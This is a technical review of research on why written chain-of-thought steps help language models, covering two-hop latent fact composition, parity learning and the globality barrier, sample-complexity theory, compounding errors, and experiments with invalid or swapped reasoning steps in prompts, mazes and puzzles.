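The steps the model chose for itself separated the two variables in 70% of runs with local data, 34% with wrongly local data and 69% with fully observed data. The last figure complicates the theory, because steps didn't help with fully observed data even though that data kept the same pairs apart and the model usually wrote suitable intermediate variables. So for steps to help, the model must also have learned the links between the variables well, which is probably harder when every sample contains dozens of irrelevant variables.

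For the 25 related pairs that did appear together in training, direct estimates were almost perfect with local data, so steps were unnecessary. Training on complete samples, with no pairs held out, can also replace reasoning, but it takes more data. Direct estimates from a model trained this way needed about 650 million tokens of training to become as accurate as free generation was after about 200 million tokens of local data. With more training, they could become more accurate.

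These gains depended on averaging over several runs. With only one or two runs, estimates with steps were worse than direct ones because the sampled values added noise. A single chain of thought from a chatbot corresponds to one run, although its intermediate facts are often much more certain than the variables in these networks.

Prystawski and colleagues concede that their worlds are very simple and that richer ones may need a more expressive language to reason in. They also consider their results more relevant to prompts without examples, like "Let's think step by step", than to the worked examples that Wei and colleagues used. Worked examples can help in ways the theory doesn't cover, such as by showing which steps to write.

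### Facts taught in separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a similar test on full-sized language models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught the models invented facts by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born, and Hay is the bridge between the two facts. Invented facts are important because a model that answers such questions about real people may just have memorised the answer.

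The researchers created 693 such trios of two people and a city. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with steps, to train the models to combine facts. The other 243 were used for testing. All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, recalled the single facts and answered most of the two-hop questions correctly when they wrote the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. The researchers could measure the probability of the correct city in two of the models, and in both it was no higher than that of a city taken from another question.

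Storing the two facts in the wrong order doesn't seem enough to explain why direct answers fail. A model can't use Hay to look up a city if it finds Hay only after the layer that stores the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. Direct answers also stayed at chance when Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces.

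When both facts were in the same training document, Llama's direct answers became more accurate than chance. The second view predicts this, because Russ and Showing now appear close together in the training text and the model can learn to connect them. The effect depended on how close the two facts were. Putting remarks about the couple's height and hobbies between them made little difference, but facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten other couples brought it back to chance.

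Models can sometimes combine separately learned facts without writing steps, so a strict version of the second view is false. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama facts that connect fictional people with real things, for example that someone's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that language. No document could have mentioned the fictional person together with Scala's creator, yet about 20% of the answers given without written steps were correct. The model correctly answered about 65% of the questions about the real things alone. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) searched all the pretraining text of the model OLMo 7B and found 13 two-hop questions that it answered correctly although the first and last entities had never appeared in the same training sequence. It answered 12 of these correctly only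 after it had learned both single facts.

Later work suggests that models need a lot of suitable training to combine facts directly. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) concludes that models can acquire the ability, but only with a lot of data. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on invented individuals and included only some of them in texts that combine facts. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions about the individuals in those texts but never about the others, even with 97% accuracy on single facts. The real people and places in OLMo's successes had probably appeared in many texts that combined other facts about them.

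### The bridge as an answer and as a starting point

Balesni and colleagues suspect the problem is how the model represents the bridge. When it learns who Russ is married to, "Hay" is an output, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token likely. When it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is an input. To answer directly, the model has to use the output of one lookup as the input to another, and the two forms may not match. A written step converts one into the other, because the model writes "Hay" as a token and then takes that token as input.

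Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this idea by changing single facts about real entities, such as a person's citizenship, and asking for the new country's head of state. After ordinary fine-tuning, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got only about 30% of these questions right when answering directly. Shi then took the original model's internal state on reading the new country's name and inserted it in a middle layer at the words that describe the country. On a fill-in version of the questions, this raised the Qwen2.5 model's accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the fine-tuning method. The second lookup, from country to head of state, evidently worked once the country was represented in the right form.

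Shi also changed the fine-tuning objective so that the model would produce this form itself. On the half-invented facts of Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's direct accuracy rose from 17% to 49%. It was 67% when the question named the real entity. In all these tests, the model had already learned about the bridge in pretraining, so the results don't explain why models fail when both facts are invented.

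Experiments with small models trained from scratch give similar evidence. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) created two separate worlds of 500 entities and trained models on single facts from both, but on two-hop sentences from only one. A standard eight-layer transformer never answered more than 1.2% of the two-hop questions about the other world correctly. A looped transformer, which ran the same four layers twice, did no better. Zhang and Chen then built three looped variants that convert the predicted bridge back into the form of an input token before the second run. When training penalised only errors in the answer, two of the three peaked at 98% to 100% correct. When training penalised errors on every token, as in ordinary language model training, the best variant peaked at 78% on average and then declined.

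The looped transformer failed even though its internal results went back through the early layers, where it could look up a fact a second time. Part of the benefit of a written token may therefore come from the form in which it returns a result, and not just from the additional serial computation described in the first view.

### Where the two views make different predictions

The second view predicts that steps won't help when the model has often seen the relevant facts or variables together. The first view has no such exception, because the number of serial operations a calculation needs doesn't depend on the training text. A model can sometimes skip the calculation, though, if it has memorised the result. The nearly perfect direct estimates for Bayes net variables that appeared together support the second view, as does the improvement when Balesni and colleagues put both facts in one document.

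The second view also predicts that written steps help on problems that need very little depth. Prystawski and colleagues repeated their experiment with other transformers, including a wide 3-layer model and a 12-layer model, and found very similar reasoning gaps. If a shortage of layers had caused the gap, the 12-layer model should have had a smaller gap.

Results are mixed when the facts appear together only in the prompt. Llama's direct answers were above chance when Balesni and colleagues listed both facts in the prompt among facts about ten other trios. But Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that large language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. They also trained a three-layer transformer on such problems, and after a long period of guessing it abruptly reached 100% accuracy, so the large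 models' guessing can't be due to a lack of layers.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an even simpler test with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that another person was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of pretraining, only the largest transformers scored about 50%, clearly better than the 33% expected from guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. The second view doesn't predict success here, because the prompt supplies both links but the model was not trained on the connection between those particular people and years.

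## Third view: written steps make a task learnable from fewer examples

According to the third view, written steps help because they make good weights easier to find. Even when weights that solve a problem exist, training may take a long time to find them, as with the three-layer transformer of Guo and colleagues, or may never find them. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. If no small change reduces the error noticeably, the model learns nothing.

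The sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples needed to learn it to a given accuracy. Learning also takes computing time, and for several of the tasks below, written steps reduce that time more than they reduce the number of examples needed.

### Parity with hidden bits

The parity problem is to decide whether a string has an odd number of ones. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can solve it by checking in parallel, for every odd number j, whether the string has at least j ones but fewer than j + 1, so the TC0 limit doesn't rule out a direct answer. In the version that is hard to learn, the learner isn't told which bits count. It gets strings of d bits, each labeled with the parity of the bits in the same k positions, and has to work out which positions those are.

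When 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. Any two different subsets give the same parity on exactly half of all strings, so a model that has identified 31 of the 32 bits does no better than one that has identified none, and gradient descent has no partial success to build on.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) starts from a 2017 theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that limits how much the gradient can depend on the hidden subset. Parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, and no single function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets. If the hidden subset is one of N equally likely ones, the variance of the gradient across subsets is at most F²/N, where F² bounds the mean squared size of the model's own gradient. For N = 1.8 × 10¹⁸, the part of the gradient that depends on the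 subset is typically less than a billionth of F, which is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit numbers.

When the model writes out running totals, each total depends on just two items, the previous total and one new bit. Suppose that bits 2, 3, 5 and 8 count and the string is 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 1. The total is odd after bit 2, even after bits 3 and 5, and odd after bit 8. For each step of the 64-bit task, the model has to find the right pair of items among fewer than 5,000 possible pairs. If odd values are written as −1 and even values as +1, the product of a total and the two items it depends on is always +1. For a wrong pair, the product averages close to zero, within about 0.01 over 10,000 examples, so the right pair is easy to distinguish.

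Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one token at a time. The network had to find the parity of half of the input bits, and the written steps gave the parities of pairs of those bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. They proved that the number of updates needed grows polynomially with d when the training data include these steps, but exponentially when the data include only answers, at least if every update uses the gradient over all the data. Updates on small batches can avoid the exponential growth, but only from elaborate starting weights designed for the purpose.

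They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a standard language model at the time, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. On 32-bit strings, the network learned the task easily within 100,000 updates when trained with steps, but had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates without them. Accuracy passed 95% soon after it rose above chance.

Their most general theorem covers every problem in P. Each of these problems has a polynomial-size circuit that solves it for inputs of a given length. If the training data include the output of every gate, the network can learn the gates one by one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems can't be learned from answers alone by any polynomial-time algorithm.

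Kim and Suzuki obtained a similar result for a one-layer transformer. They used teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each step from the correct earlier steps instead of its own. A single large gradient update is then enough, given somewhat more than d² examples. If the model has to build on its own steps during training, early mistakes spoil all later steps, so Kim and Suzuki added a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones carry information. With this filter, log₂ k updates are enough, or five when 32 bits matter. The training data still contain the correct value of every step.

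In their experiments with 64-bit strings and 100,000 examples, the model trained only on answers gave nearly the same output for every string, and adding layers didn't help. A model trained on the steps with neither teacher forcing nor the filter learned some of the steps, but its final answers stayed at chance. With either technique added, the model solved the task.

The simplified transformer limits what this work implies about language models, because its attention depends only on a token's position and its fixed feedforward function already turns the average of two bits into their parity. Parity is also easy for other algorithms. Each example is a linear equation about which bits count, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving such equations, finds those bits from about d examples in about d³ operations. For 64 bits, about 64 question-answer pairs would thus contain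 nearly all the information needed, but gradient descent on those pairs can't extract it.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a measure of this difficulty that applies to any task. The globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, reveal something about the answer. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set S of positions for which the mutual information I(X[S], P; Y) is at least 1/nᶜ for some constant c, where X[S] is the tokens at those positions, P is the token counts, Y is the answer and n is the input length. The parity of a whole string has degree 0 because the token counts alone determine it. The parity of k hidden bits has degree k when k is at most n/2, because any k − 1 bits reveal nothing. Writing out running totals reduces the degree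 of each step to 2.

In the main example, the input lists the links of either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points, and the model has to decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn this for n = 7 or more within 100,000 updates, and the difficulty grew just as steeply for larger models. The failure probably wasn't due to too few layers, since combining links in pairs covers a distance of seven in three rounds. Transformers learned the task easily when the training data included a scratchpad that follows the ring from point to point.

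Randomly drawn networks are much easier, and a transformer passed 80% accuracy on them after about 2,000 updates. Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it used shortcuts, such as the number of links a point has, instead of tracing a path.

They conjecture that a transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They proved only that it can't do so when the degree grows, for one variant of the ring task and under technical assumptions about the network and its training. The proof also covers a transformer that may write a scratchpad but gets no guidance on what to put there, so extra tokens alone don't help in that case. Reinforcement learning often rewards reasoning models only for their final answers. This is consistent with the proof because those models start from pretraining and already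 write useful steps some of the time.

### How many examples the steps save

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* without reference to transformers or gradient descent. In their setup, an unknown rule from a known class generates one token at a time, each based on the text so far, and the T-th token is the answer. One learner is given questions with their answers, and another is also given the T − 1 intermediate tokens. Both must predict the answers to new questions.

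The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the class, D. For rules that output 0 or 1, D is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. A learner that sees the steps of m examples knows all mT texts to which the rule was applied. Without the steps, each question could have continued in up to 2ᵀ ways, so the learner must allow for about m × 2ᵀ texts. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of these counts, so it grows with D × log T when the steps are visible and with D × T when they are hidden. For D = 10 and T = 1,000, that is roughly 100 examples with visible steps and 10,000 with hidden steps, ignoring constants and the desired accuracy.

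Some classes need D × T examples without steps, but many don't. If a class contains finitely many rules, the logarithm of the number of rules is enough examples with or without steps, however long the chain is. Joshi and colleagues studied linear thresholds, which output 1 when a weighted sum of the last d bits is large enough. They don't know whether steps reduce the number of examples needed for this class. The reduction in computing time is much clearer. With steps, linear programming finds a suitable rule in polynomial time. Without them, no polynomial-time method exists if certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That hardness follows from the security of RSA encryption, among other assumptions. Joshi and colleagues call this computational gap perhaps the biggest advantage of training on steps.

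In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the remaining dependence on T, proving that with visible steps the number of examples needed does not grow with the length of the chain if D is finite. With answers only, practically any growth rate in T between constant and linear occurs for some class. Their bound for visible steps contained a factor that can be exponential in D. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) credit Li (2026) with the best possible bound, but Li's method is far too slow to use.

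Their own method reaches the same bound for two-token alphabets by training several models on random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote at every token. A single model has to be right at every step, which can add a factor of log T to the number of examples needed. With voting, it is enough for most models to be right at each step, and different models may fail at different steps. For 1,000 steps and a 5% chance that training fails, 16 models are enough.

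*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves a limit on how many examples written steps can save. If n examples with steps are enough for an error of ε/24, then about 40M(n + 1)/ε examples with answers only are enough for an error of ε, where M is the length of the chain. The proof uses a learner that fills in the missing steps in every possible way, trains on each version and uses fresh question-answer pairs to choose among the results. The number of versions is exponential in nM, so this method keeps the number of examples down but takes an infeasible amount of computing time.

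### Problems longer than those in training

A model that has learned the individual steps often can't repeat them on longer problems. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on ring tasks that took 6 steps. It solved tasks of that length perfectly but failed on tasks that took 12. The researchers then introduced an inductive scratchpad, in which the model can attend only to the question and the latest state when writing the next one. This version generalised to the longer tasks. With it, models trained on parity problems of up to 30 bits handled 50 to 55 bits, and models trained on 10-digit addition handled 18 digits.

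*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent learns to track an object through a series of shuffles if the training data contain the intermediate states. With five objects this problem is NC1-complete, so the theorem partly answers whether transformers learn what Merrill and Sabharwal showed they can compute with written steps.

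How well a model trained on short problems solves longer ones depends on the task. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with turning a dial, training on short problems is enough for much longer ones. When many actions can produce the same change, as when different shuffles move an object from second place to fourth, the ambiguity makes attention less focused on the relevant tokens, and the model handles only problems a constant factor longer than those it trained on. Huang and colleagues extended this range by training the model on its own solutions and doubling the problem length at each stage. People or a program have to supply correct steps only for the first stage.

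### Compounding errors

Every step is also a chance to make a mistake. If steps fail independently at rate e and any failure ruins the answer, a chain of n steps is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 50-step chain is right about 61% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires about 99.8% accuracy per step. Wies and colleagues use a bound that doesn't require independence. The answer's error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured with all earlier steps correct.

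Checking and resampling can greatly change these figures. Suppose a check catches a share c of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model retries each rejected step until one is accepted. The error rate of accepted steps then falls from e to e(1 − c)/(1 − ec). With e = 1% and c = 90%, that is about 0.1%, and the model writes less than 1% more steps. The model can instead write several whole chains and keep one whose answer passes a test. The table assumes that errors are independent and, in the last column, that the test of the answer is perfect.

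| Steps | One chain | Each step checked (c = 90%) | Best of five chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 51% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60% | 3% |

Resampling whole chains works well when a single chain has a fair chance of success, but long chains need checks along the way. When the answer can't be tested, a majority vote can help. If each chain is right 61% of the time, the majority of 101 chains is right about 98% of the time, even if all the wrong chains give the same answer. These gains depend on errors being independent across attempts. A model that misreads the question will probably misread it in most of its chains, and a new attempt at a failed step may repeat the mistake.

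*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit of steps with 7 × 26. A chain can break this into 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182, so a model trained only on such elementary operations can answer a kind of question it has never seen. In practice, an error in one step can also shrink or grow in later steps. If the model wrote 15 for 7 × 2, the next step would turn an error of 1 into an error of 10.

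The expected error is at most the sum of two parts. The first is the error on the last question when all the earlier steps are correct. The second is the error from arriving at a different last question because of earlier mistakes. This second part stays bounded, grows linearly or grows exponentially with the number of steps, depending on how strongly errors carry over from one step to the next. Without some limit on that carry-over, it can be arbitrarily large, even if the model's answer to every single question is close to correct.

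Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, examined how the amount of step data affects this stability. They trained a model on the successive estimates that gradient descent produces in linear regression, then had it continue for more steps than its training chains contained. With enough data, the model recovered the exact procedure and could continue correctly. With less, its errors stayed bounded, accumulated or multiplied. When each problem came with few data points, adding step data at first made long chains worse, because a partly learned procedure can be unstable when repeated. A model trained on steps can therefore still fail on long chains even when its individual steps look good.

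### Learning from steps in the prompt

The positive results so far, including Kim and Suzuki's version without teacher forcing, assume that correct steps are available in training, at least at the start. The main exception is the bound in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, which needs exponential computing time. Chain-of-thought prompting is different because it doesn't change the weights.

*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as evidence about which task the user has in mind. In one example, the task is to double a country's telephone code. The pair "United States, 2" fits many possible tasks, but adding the step that the country's code is 1 eliminates most of them. When the examples included such steps, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 162 for Japan, whose code is 81. It failed when the examples contained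 only countries and answers.

In this theory, a well-trained model averages the predictions for every possible task, weighting each by the task's probability given the examples. This is called Bayesian model averaging. Each further example multiplies the odds against a wrong task. If each one halves the odds of that task on average, ten examples reduce them about a thousandfold. The error from misidentifying the task therefore falls exponentially with the number of examples, leaving the error from pretraining. Written steps help on average, but they can hurt on a particular task if they carry too little information.

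Hu and colleagues assume that the pretraining text already contains reasoning chains of the same kind. Jiao, Lai and colleagues object in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) that this assumption may hide how the ability arises from ordinary text. They argue that worked examples lead the model to split an unfamiliar task into simpler ones that it mastered separately in pretraining. This account is closer to the third view, because the model never has to learn the whole task.

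Helping the model identify the task can't be the only benefit of written steps. Worked examples that put the steps after the answer give much the same information about the task as examples that put them before it, yet they didn't help LaMDA on GSM8K.

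## Fourth view: written steps copy the form of worked solutions

Training text contains many worked solutions, which often end in correct answers. On the fourth view, written steps help a model because they imitate these solutions. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argues for a version of this view in *Position* (2025). The group objects to calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" and suggests that the tokens may help because they follow a consistent pattern in the training data, regardless of their meaning. It also sees little reason to expect reinforcement learning to make the steps more valid, since such training usually rewards only the answers.

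Sceptics may claim that the steps are not human-like reasoning, or even a valid argument for the answer. They may also claim that the model would do just as well without the steps. These claims need different evidence. A pupil who does long division by rote may not understand why the method works but still needs to write down the digits. Similarly, evidence that a model imitates worked solutions doesn't show that it could do without the steps.

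### Invalid examples in the prompt

If models learn how to reason from the examples in a prompt, examples with bad reasoning should hurt their performance. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this on a version of GPT-3 in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They made the reasoning in every example invalid but kept the correct final answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps are 42 − 32 = 10, 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, where the 6 appears nowhere in the problem.

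The table shows accuracy on 800 GSM8K problems and the score on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts. The Bamboogle score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

| Steps in the examples | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| In scrambled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| About something else | 11.0 | 23.9 |

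Wang and colleagues report that examples with invalid steps kept over 80–90% of the performance achieved with valid steps, but that figure includes what the model achieves with no steps. The invalid examples kept about 73% of the gain over direct answers on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle.

The model's own steps were mostly sound, and when it got the right answer after invalid examples, they almost always led there validly. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned little from the examples about how to reason, presumably because it had already learned this in pretraining. It doesn't show that invalid steps produce correct answers. The results with irrelevant examples support this reading. In that condition, 15 of the 20 responses that the researchers read were about something other than the question, and accuracy on GSM8K fell below that of direct answers.

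Critics objected that such studies covered only a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex. One of their invalid examples simplifies "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. On average, Codex scored slightly lower with invalid examples than with valid ones, but higher than with examples that gave only answers, although results varied greatly between tasks. They also found mistakes in the published prompts for at least three of the tasks. One prompt replaces −41 with −61 and then gives −61 × −3 as 123, which is the right answer for −41 × −3.

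### Stacks of blocks

Worked examples might still teach a model a procedure it can apply to larger problems. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this with Blocksworld, a standard planning problem that involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The examples showed how to build stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems used up to 20 blocks.

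GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems without examples and 59.3% with examples of a procedure specific to them. A more general prompt, which explained why each action in a plan was possible, raised its accuracy only to 6.9%. The gains faded quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns and did not learn the procedure.

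Their results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. One prompt showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by taking all the stacks apart and then building the new ones. GPT-4 solved 51.3% of the single-stack problems with this prompt. Claude 3 Opus scored 37.1% with this general method, compared with 24.5% with the narrow one.

Performance on longer problems also depended on the task. When GPT-4-Turbo tracked a coin through a series of flips, its accuracy fell below 90% only at 31 flips. When it joined the last letters of many words, it tended to write the right letters in the wrong order or number, which does look like imitation of form. Stechly and colleagues also tested long arithmetic expressions with one-digit numbers. Five models solved all 118 possible single calculations, so the researchers ruled out accumulating errors as the reason the models failed on long expressions.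 But each step of a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else correctly, which the single calculations don't test.

None of the models in this study was a reasoning model, and current models succeed at such planning problems. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on standard benchmarks. The test set in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) includes Blocksworld problems with 5 to 477 blocks. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in a set that the researchers had chosen to be hard for conventional planners. With a limit of 300 seconds per problem, the planner OPTIC solved 22 of them and Fast Downward solved 13. Fast Downward had solved every problem that Stechly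 and colleagues set in 2024.

The failures of 2024 therefore did not reflect a permanent limit on what models can do with written steps. The later successes don't show what the steps contribute, however, because the newer models differ in both training and chain length.

### Steps taken from other problems

In prompting experiments, the model has already learned from pretraining what worked solutions look like and how to write valid ones. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues controlled what models learned by training them from scratch, with about 380 million parameters, to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

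The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the cell with the lowest total of distance from the start plus estimated distance to the goal. The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with only their routes. They trained a second model on the record of the A* search for each maze as well. For a third, they shuffled the records to pair each maze with the record from a different maze.

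On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained without search records found a valid route in 10.0% of cases, the model trained on correct records in 79.9%, and the model trained on swapped records in 83.3%. On a second kind of maze, which can contain loops, the success rate was 56.2% with correct records and 89.1% with swapped ones. Reinforcement learning raised the rates on the first kind to 89.6% and 99.5%, respectively. The model trained on swapped records never wrote a valid search record, even when its route was valid.

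This is strong evidence that steps can help even when they aren't about the problem. It is also evidence against the claim that steps have no effect, since accuracy was eight times as high with irrelevant records as with none. Consistency seemed to matter, because when the researchers swapped only some of the records in a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%. A search record often runs to thousands of tokens, so the benefit might come from the extra forward passes. Experiments with meaningless tokens test this possibility more directly.

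The irrelevant steps did not help in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Kambhampati also co-wrote. The study trained models with 124 million parameters on iGSM, a set of artificial school mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. Training problems took up to 15 operations. The table shows accuracy on new problems, where always answering zero would score about 15%.

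| Steps in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Steps from another problem were slightly worse than no steps. The average was as high as 81.7% only because many of the problems were short, and the model solved nearly all those with up to four operations. On problems with 15 operations, valid steps raised accuracy from 25% to 99%. Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences did not lower accuracy, perhaps because the model could work out one or two early results without writing them properly.

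Even after training on valid steps, the model reached some correct answers through invalid ones. The share of correct answers with invalid steps rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. In about half of these cases on the hardest problems, the text and arithmetic looked fine, but a step used the wrong quantity. So a reader can't assume that the steps before a correct answer justify it. Puduppully and colleagues stress that their conclusions are narrower than the claim that chain of thought doesn't matter.

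It is unclear why irrelevant steps helped with mazes but not with arithmetic, since the studies differ in task, model size and the length of the steps. Both mainly trained small models from scratch on a single task. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3 8B on mazes, with largely similar results. However, neither study shows what happens in a model that has learned many kinds of reasoning from ordinary text.

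The form of the steps also matters as a starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on eight very short examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, which can only have taught it the layout. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the model solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% when it had started from thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% when it had started from no examples.

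The content of the steps still mattered before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on correct solutions gave a score of 43.6%, compared with an average of 13.8% for fully corrupted ones. The gap was partly due to wrong answers in some of the corrupted sets. Reinforcement learning may then have made the model's steps much better than those it started with.

### Familiar operations in new combinations

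Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that steps help only on problems close to the training data. They trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. A typical problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

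The models got every problem right when the combination of operations was familiar, but only 0.01% right when both operations were familiar and the combination was new. In one such test, the training data covered every pair of operations except moving the first letter twice. The models wrote the correct intermediate step but gave the wrong answer. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. The pattern was similar for models of very different sizes, and for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning on these tasks.

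These are clear failures to generalise, but a model that fails on new combinations may still be computing its answers on familiar ones. The models also learned the new combinations quickly when these made up about 0.015% of the data in further training. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on similar patterns, but it also suggests that the models already had most of what they needed to handle the new combinations.

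Their theorem adds little support. It bounds the error on test problems by the training error plus 2BΔ and a small term that depends on the sample size. B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. If the two distributions don't overlap, Δ is 1 and the theorem only guarantees an error below about 2B, which is true of any model. The theorem applies equally to models that answer directly.

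Other training data lead to better generalisation. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, proved that a model can solve a long task without having seen a complete solution. Its error is at most a constant times the sum of its errors on the individual steps, and the constant doesn't depend on the number of steps. In their experiments, models trained on short chains solved longer ones, provided that the steps kept track of the current state. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer trained by reinforcement learning on problems of at most four steps that generalised to problems of up to 11.

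The theorem of Liang and colleagues assumes that the model was trained on each step in the situations where the long task needs it. The test by Zhao and colleagues did not meet this assumption, because the instruction to move the first letter twice was itself new, so the two results are compatible. Intermediate steps can help a model solve problems beyond those it was trained on, but only if it has learned the individual steps in a form it can reuse.

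### Puzzles of growing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

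The Apple researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, using a limit of 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the reasoning models did no better or slightly worse. On medium ones they did better, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the steps contribute nothing. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero with or without reasoning. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made no real difference.

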